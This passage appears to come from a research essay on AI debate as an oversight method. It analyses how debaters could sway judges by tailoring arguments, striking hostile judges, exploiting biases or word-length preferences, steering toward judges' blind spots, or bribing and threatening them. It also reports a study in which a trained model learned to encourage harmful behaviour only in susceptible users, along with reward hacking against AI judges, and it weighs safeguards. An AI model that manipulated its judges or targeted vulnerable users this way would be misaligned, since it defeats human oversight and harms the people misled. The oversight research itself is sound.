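The same researchers then tested tailoring with AI judges. GPT-4o judged in the role of each human participant, using that person's background and answers to questions about COVID-19. The judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters could read this profile and 77.3 percent when they couldn't. The 1.2-point gap could easily be chance if the researchers ran about as many debates as in the human study, which had 448.

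Tailoring didn't make the judges less accurate, but this was a weak test. Both debaters saw the profile, so the one defending the truth could tailor its case as well as its opponent could. As with a trial in which both lawyers are good at picking jurors, the result can't show what an informed debater would gain against an uninformed one. The judges also questioned the debaters between rounds, so a debater without the profile could still pick up hints about what the judge believed, which would shrink the difference between the two conditions.

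In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues on subjective questions, debaters often changed sides to suit the judge described to them. The researchers first established what each of four models believed by asking every question several times and in different words. They kept only the questions on which all the models gave stable answers, then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For instance, a model that put doing one's duty above punishing wrongdoers might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

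The models rarely switched without a description. When they had a description, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more readily if they would have no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more readily if they would have one.

It is harder to say whether switching sides helped debaters win, because the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't play that role. The researchers leave open how a debater's choice of side affects its win rate. They found that models won more often when they argued for what they believed, and they take this as support for the idea behind AI debate, that lying convincingly is hard.

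Another possible explanation is that the judge was also a language model and may well have shared many of the debaters' views. All four debaters, for example, consistently ranked obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge did too, a debater arguing for its own view was also arguing for the judge's. A model that switched sides to match the fictional judge's views would then have been arguing against the real judge's.

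This explanation better fits one of the study's odder results. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who believed what, it rated arguments against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The debaters could apparently make a good case for a view they didn't hold, but they lost anyway. On this reading, agreeing with the judge helps a debater, and acting on a wrong profile does some harm. Researchers could check this by giving the judge the same character description that the debaters receive.

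In 2026, Carro and colleagues gave AI judges beliefs but hid those beliefs from the debaters. They instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true general belief about a topic and others to hold a false one. Judges with the true belief answered a related question correctly 91 percent of the time before the debate and 93 percent after it. Judges with the false belief went from 13 percent to 8 percent. The AI judges moved slightly further in the direction they already leaned, while human judges in the same study became more accurate overall.

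Anyone who knew such a judge's assigned belief could have predicted its verdict more than nine times out of ten, which is better than any forecast of jurors' votes described earlier. But a debater who can predict a verdict can't necessarily change it. If a judge hardly responds to argument, tailoring arguments to it will achieve little, and the debater can use the prediction only by influencing who judges. Other models were less rigid. Among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief, accuracy rose from 4 to 20 percent after the debate. Beliefs that a model has been instructed to hold may also be harder to change than a real person's.

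### How training can find susceptible people

In all these experiments, researchers either gave the model a profile or withheld one. A model can also learn to treat people differently without a profile or an instruction to tailor its responses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now well out of date.

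The model was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, it acted as a therapist for people tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to go ahead. A short background text hinted at which kind each user was by suggesting either that they made their own decisions or that they were gullible and relied heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

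An example shows why training leads to this behaviour. Suppose that 98 users out of 100 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which earns 98 approvals. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn all 100. The other 98 users still get sound advice, so their feedback doesn't discourage the behaviour.

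The model's replies vary a little at random, and occasionally a reply to a susceptible user is more indulgent than usual. That user approves, and training makes similar replies more likely after similar background texts. Other users give indulgent replies a thumbs-down, so training makes such replies less likely after their background texts. Over several rounds, the model comes to behave quite differently toward the two groups. This requires only a cue that the model can detect and feedback that varies with the cue, not a plan or an explicit concept of a vulnerable person.

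Manipulation that targets only some users is hard to catch, because the model behaves well when tested on ordinary users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and, separately, using another model to filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings, but filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

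But the experiment made targeting easy to learn, because the researchers wrote the cue into each user's background and the two groups wanted opposite things. Real people seem to differ much less in which political arguments persuade them. In the 2025 persuasion study, a reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real conversations, with personal data for about half of them, and that data improved its results by less than a point.

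That average could still hide a susceptible minority. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring adds about half a point for everyone, or equally that it adds about 21 points for one person in fifty and nothing for the rest. In the second case, a debater facing a susceptible judge would gain far more than the average.

In later work, Wells and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train debaters with a weaker AI as judge. According to the review in Carro and colleagues (2026), accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that models trained through debate gamed their rewards less than models trained on ordinary feedback from an AI. So debate training seems to reduce this kind of behaviour without eliminating it.

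Singling out susceptible judges differs from exploiting a weakness in one judge model because it requires that judges differ and that the debater can tell which kind it is facing. In a theoretical paper cited in the same review, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that errors shared by all the judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a more diverse jury may reduce this risk. But if anything in the debate reveals who is judging, a debater trained with more varied judges also has more differences to learn from.

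## Applying the evidence to an AI debater and its judge pool

An AI debater that could strike judges the way lawyers strike jurors might gain a good deal if its opponent couldn't do the same. Nobody has tested this, but the wrongful-termination study by Naik and colleagues contains enough detail for a rough estimate. The figures below are a new calculation from the study's published results.

### Twelve strikes in a pool of 36

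Suppose a debate has 36 available judges who lean like the mock jurors in that study, 57 percent of whom voted for the plaintiff. The debater has the less popular side, so on average 20.5 of the 36 judges would vote for its opponent. Each side strikes 12 judges. Of the 12 who remain, one is a spare and 11 vote, which rules out a tie. Real jury selection can be similar. According to Ford, Alabama's rules require a list of at least 18, 24 or 36 potential jurors, depending on how serious the charge is.

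The consultants marked 82 of the 137 test jurors as leaning towards the plaintiff, and 59 of those 82 (72 percent) voted that way, as did 19 of the other 55 (35 percent). The random forest marked 81 jurors as leaning towards the plaintiff, and 67 of them (83 percent) voted that way, as did 11 of the other 56 (20 percent).

With predictions as good as the consultants', the debater would mark 21 or 22 of the 36 judges as hostile and strike 12 of them. About 8.6 of those 12 (12 × 0.72) would have voted for the opponent and the other 3.4 for the debater. That leaves 24 judges, of whom 11.9, or 49 percent, favour the opponent. If the opponent then strikes 12 of the 24 blindly, the percentage stays the same on average.

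The opponent wins if at least six of the 11 judges vote for it. If each judge independently votes for the opponent with probability p, its chance of winning is the sum of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k) for k from 6 to 11. Where a cell in this table has two figures, the first uses the consultants' predictions and the second the random forest's.

| Who strikes using predictions | Opponent's expected share of votes | Opponent's chance of winning |
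|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 57% | 68% |
| Only the debater | 49% / 44% | 48% / 34% |
| Both sides | 64% / 68% | 84% / 90% |
| Only the opponent | 68% / 76% | 90% / 97% |

Predictions like the consultants' would give the debater an even chance of winning a debate it usually loses, and predictions like the random forest's would make it more likely to win than lose.

When both sides use the same predictions, the opponent does better than it would without strikes, because equal strikes enlarge the existing majority, as in Ford's model. The debater would therefore prefer a rule against strikes, but if the opponent has them, the debater should still use its own.

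An overseer should worry about this when the popular answer is wrong. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, most of the human judges had the wrong answer before the debate, and well-informed strikes by both sides would probably have increased the share of such judges on the panel.

### What the estimate depends on

The opponent's share depends heavily on the accuracy of the predictions, which the study measured on a small sample. Given sampling error alone, the share could be anywhere from about 45 to 54 percent with the consultants' predictions, and from 40 to 48 percent with the random forest's.

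The calculation also treats every judge marked as hostile the same way. A debater that knew which of its predictions were most reliable would act on those first and gain more. At the limit, perfect knowledge of all 36 votes would cut the opponent's share to 35 percent and the opponent's chance of winning to 16 percent.

Other assumptions favor the debater. The random forest learned from verdicts on the same case and used candid answers to a full questionnaire. A debater facing a new question and judges it knew little about would do worse, and might do no better than striking judges at random.

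The number of strikes matters about as much as the quality of the predictions. With six strikes, the debater could cut the opponent's share only to 54 or 52 percent. If it could fill all 11 seats with judges it had marked as friendly, the opponent's share would fall to 35 or 20 percent, and the opponent would win 14 or 1 percent of debates. Letting a debater choose its judges is therefore far more dangerous than letting it remove a third of them.

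The chances of winning also depend on the 11 judges voting independently. If ten of them always followed the other one, the panel would behave like a single judge, and the opponent's chance of winning would equal its share of the votes. Twelve strikes would then lower that chance by 8 or 13 points, compared with 20 or 34 points when judges vote independently.

Real panels fall somewhere in between, and panels of AI judges may be closer to the single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best jury of three models was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best model alone, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

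### How an AI debate differs from a trial

An AI debater could know much more about its judges than a lawyer knows about jurors. Brokerage firms seem to have gained from striking arbitrators who had only about 11 cases each on record, and an AI judge could have thousands. The judge model in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues was so consistent that a debater could usually have predicted its next verdict on a question from its earlier verdicts on the same question, without any profile. If the judge is a model that anyone can run, a debater could also test its arguments on a copy beforehand, which no lawyer can do with a juror.

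A debater in training also gets far more feedback than a lawyer does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and the share of votes became the reward. When the model trained only as a solver, it learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6.

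That is good news for debate, but it depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic's replies grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain itself. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The critic had no profile of the judge and didn't need one, since it faced the same judge every time.

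Other differences work against the debater. Its opponent is often a copy of the same model, so it can't rely on being the better advocate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a stronger debater can be expected to win even from a position that favours the weaker one. But a debater with records of the judges would keep that advantage even over an equally able copy that had none.

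Who the judges are also matters less when they can check the evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate after a debate. If a debater defending the false answers could have replaced every mainstream judge with a sceptic, its win rate would have risen only from about 29 percent to 31 percent. It might have gained more by selecting judges on something other than their general views about the pandemic.

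AI judges with instructed beliefs were very different. In one of the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate until they agreed. When two of the three were told to hold a true belief about the topic, the panel was right 82 percent of the time. The average over all the panels was 44 percent, so panels with two false-belief judges, just one more than in the first group, must have been right only about 6 percent of the time.

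A debater that could swap one judge on such a panel would control most of its verdicts. The instructions may exaggerate this effect, though. Judges were asked to respond from an assigned perspective but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, and some may have followed only the first instruction.

An AI debater probably gains most from targeting its judges on questions of value, because judges who accept the same facts can still vote differently. The wrongful-termination case was partly such a question, since it depended on what counts as fair treatment at work. The 36-judge estimate is therefore more plausible for moral and political disputes than for questions with a checkable answer, where it is probably much too high.

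### Profiling without strikes

Most debate designs give debaters no strikes, which may leave tailoring as the main way to exploit what they know about their judges.

On the best current evidence, tailoring looks weaker than selection. The study with 77,000 participants suggests that using personal data moves about one more person in a hundred across the middle of the scale. If tailoring had that effect on each of the 11 judges, the opponent's chance of winning would fall from 68 to about 66 percent. The small GPT-4 experiment suggests an effect nearer ten in a hundred, which would lower the opponent's chance to 42 percent.

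Both calculations assume that the debater can tailor its case to every judge at once, which is hard if they all read the same transcript. But the debater needs only six votes out of 11. If it knew which judges were wavering, it could write for them and ignore the rest.

A debater may gain as much from tricks that work on people in general as from targeting particular judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) created 68 AI debates about detective stories. In each, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, they had a model rewrite one side's arguments to exploit a common bias. The rewritten arguments used technical jargon, fallacies or extra length, or tried to anchor readers on information they had already seen.

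Each of the 369 participants judged one debate, and the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The 12 strikes based on the consultants' predictions moved the vote share by about 7.5 points. So a debater with no information about its judges might gain as much from these tricks as from removing a third of the pool with a consultant's help.

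Two features of the experiment probably made the tricks look stronger than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy. However, an AI debater could also screen its arguments on model judges before showing them to people.

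Where a lawyer would choose jurors to suit the case, a debater can also choose a question to suit the judge. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argued that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. In many theoretical versions of debate, a large question splits into smaller ones until the judge has to answer only one of them. Suppose a judge is wrong about one ordinary question in a hundred. If trained debaters learn which questions those are, most debates could end on one of them.

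UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial defence. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, say 1 percent. Ideally, Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold up if the judge were wrong about any 1 percent of the questions.

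The difficulty is deciding which questions the 1 percent is a fraction of. If it means 1 percent of the questions people normally get, debaters may steer towards strange questions on which judges are wrong much more often. If it means 1 percent of the questions that come up in debates, someone has to show that judges are that accurate on them, and many of those questions have no verified answers to check against.

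### Safeguards and their costs

Researchers have chosen judges in different ways. Carro and colleagues assigned people to debates at random, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited them for their beliefs, and Kenton and colleagues used one fixed model. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists open problems in pooling judges' answers, weighting them and letting judges talk to one another. The list doesn't cover who may choose judges, remove them or see their records, although courts and arbitration bodies have detailed rules on these questions.

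Most of the obvious safeguards block one particular route to an advantage:

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No strikes | Debaters removing hostile judges | The overseer must find and remove badly biased judges |
| Random assignment | Debaters getting their cases in front of friendly judges | Experts may not get the questions they know most about |
| Hidden identities | Looking up a judge's background | Judges may have to stay silent, and outsiders can't check who they are |
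| Withheld vote histories | Learning how a particular judge votes | Outsiders can't use the records to look for bias |
| Fresh judges | Learning a judge's habits over many debates | Constant recruitment, and less experienced judges |
| Equal information | One side knowing more about the judges than the other | A dishonest debater gets the information too |

Assigning judges at random and banning strikes would together remove the whole gain in the 36-judge estimate, with few drawbacks. Debaters could still report a judge with an obvious conflict of interest, much as lawyers challenge jurors for cause, as long as someone else decided whether to remove the judge.

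Random assignment doesn't help if a debater can influence who is in the pool or how much each vote counts. Weighting votes can still be useful. When Carro and colleagues weighted human judges' votes by their stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it, the best result of any method they tried. But a debater could exploit such weights by making the judges who favor it more confident. UK AISI also raises the possibility of giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. An overseer could measure this on questions with known answers before any debate that matters.

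Hiding a judge's identity works only if the judge doesn't reveal it, and judges who ask questions reveal a lot about themselves. Keeping judges silent may not reduce their accuracy much. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared people who could question the debaters with people who only read the debate, and found them equally accurate. This is only one study, and questions may matter more when a debate is harder to follow. But it suggests designers could start with silent judges and allow questions only where they clearly help.

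Keeping the judges' identities secret can't stop a debater from appealing to whoever is reading. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that debaters might try to bribe or threaten a judge, and that this could work even if they couldn't follow through, as long as the judge believed them. An overseer would need to screen the transcripts for such messages, since the judge who receives one may have a reason not to report it.

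A debater that learns by winning can infer from its reward how the judges voted, so the votes are hard to withhold from it. An overseer can make it harder for the debater to learn what persuades any one judge by averaging the votes of many judges and removing anything in the debate that indicates who they are. The debater can still learn what persuades the pool as a whole, and it can discover a weakness that most of the pool shares, as the critic did with long answers.

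Using new judges for every debate would make individual judges' habits useless to a debater, but it is expensive. Carro and colleagues let each person judge only one debate. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes, so a new panel of 11 at that rate would cost about $50 per debate. That is a trivial amount for an important decision, but 100,000 training debates would cost $5 million, and expert judges would cost far more. Developers will probably use AI judges for most training, as Kenton and colleagues did, and use new human judges for occasional checks. If a debater wins much more often before its usual judge than before people it has never faced, it has probably learned to exploit that judge.

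Voudouris proposes having juries of people oversee debates, though this helps only if the jurors make different mistakes. In the 2026 experiments, majority votes by human panels were right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 63 percent after it, and letting people discuss the debate as a group did not improve accuracy further. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges built from different models with different personas, from 58 to 64 percent. When the panel was seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell slightly after discussion, from 51 to 48 percent, though the drop could be due to chance.

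So a designer has good reason to want a varied pool, even though variety makes selection and tailoring possible. If all the judges were identical, a debater would gain nothing by striking any of them, but could exploit the same weakness in them all. A varied pool with random assignment and identities hidden from the debater seems the better choice, because those two safeguards are easy to put in place and shared errors are hard to fix afterwards.

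Giving both debaters the same information about the judges is a poor substitute for giving it to neither. If the debaters can also strike judges, the information lets the more popular side increase its lead, as in the 36-judge estimate. If they can't, it gives an honest debater a chance to answer tailored arguments, but it also helps a dishonest one write them. Sharing information makes most sense when one debater already knows about the judges, perhaps because it trained on their verdicts, and that knowledge can't be removed. The overseer could then give the opponent the same records or bring in new judges.
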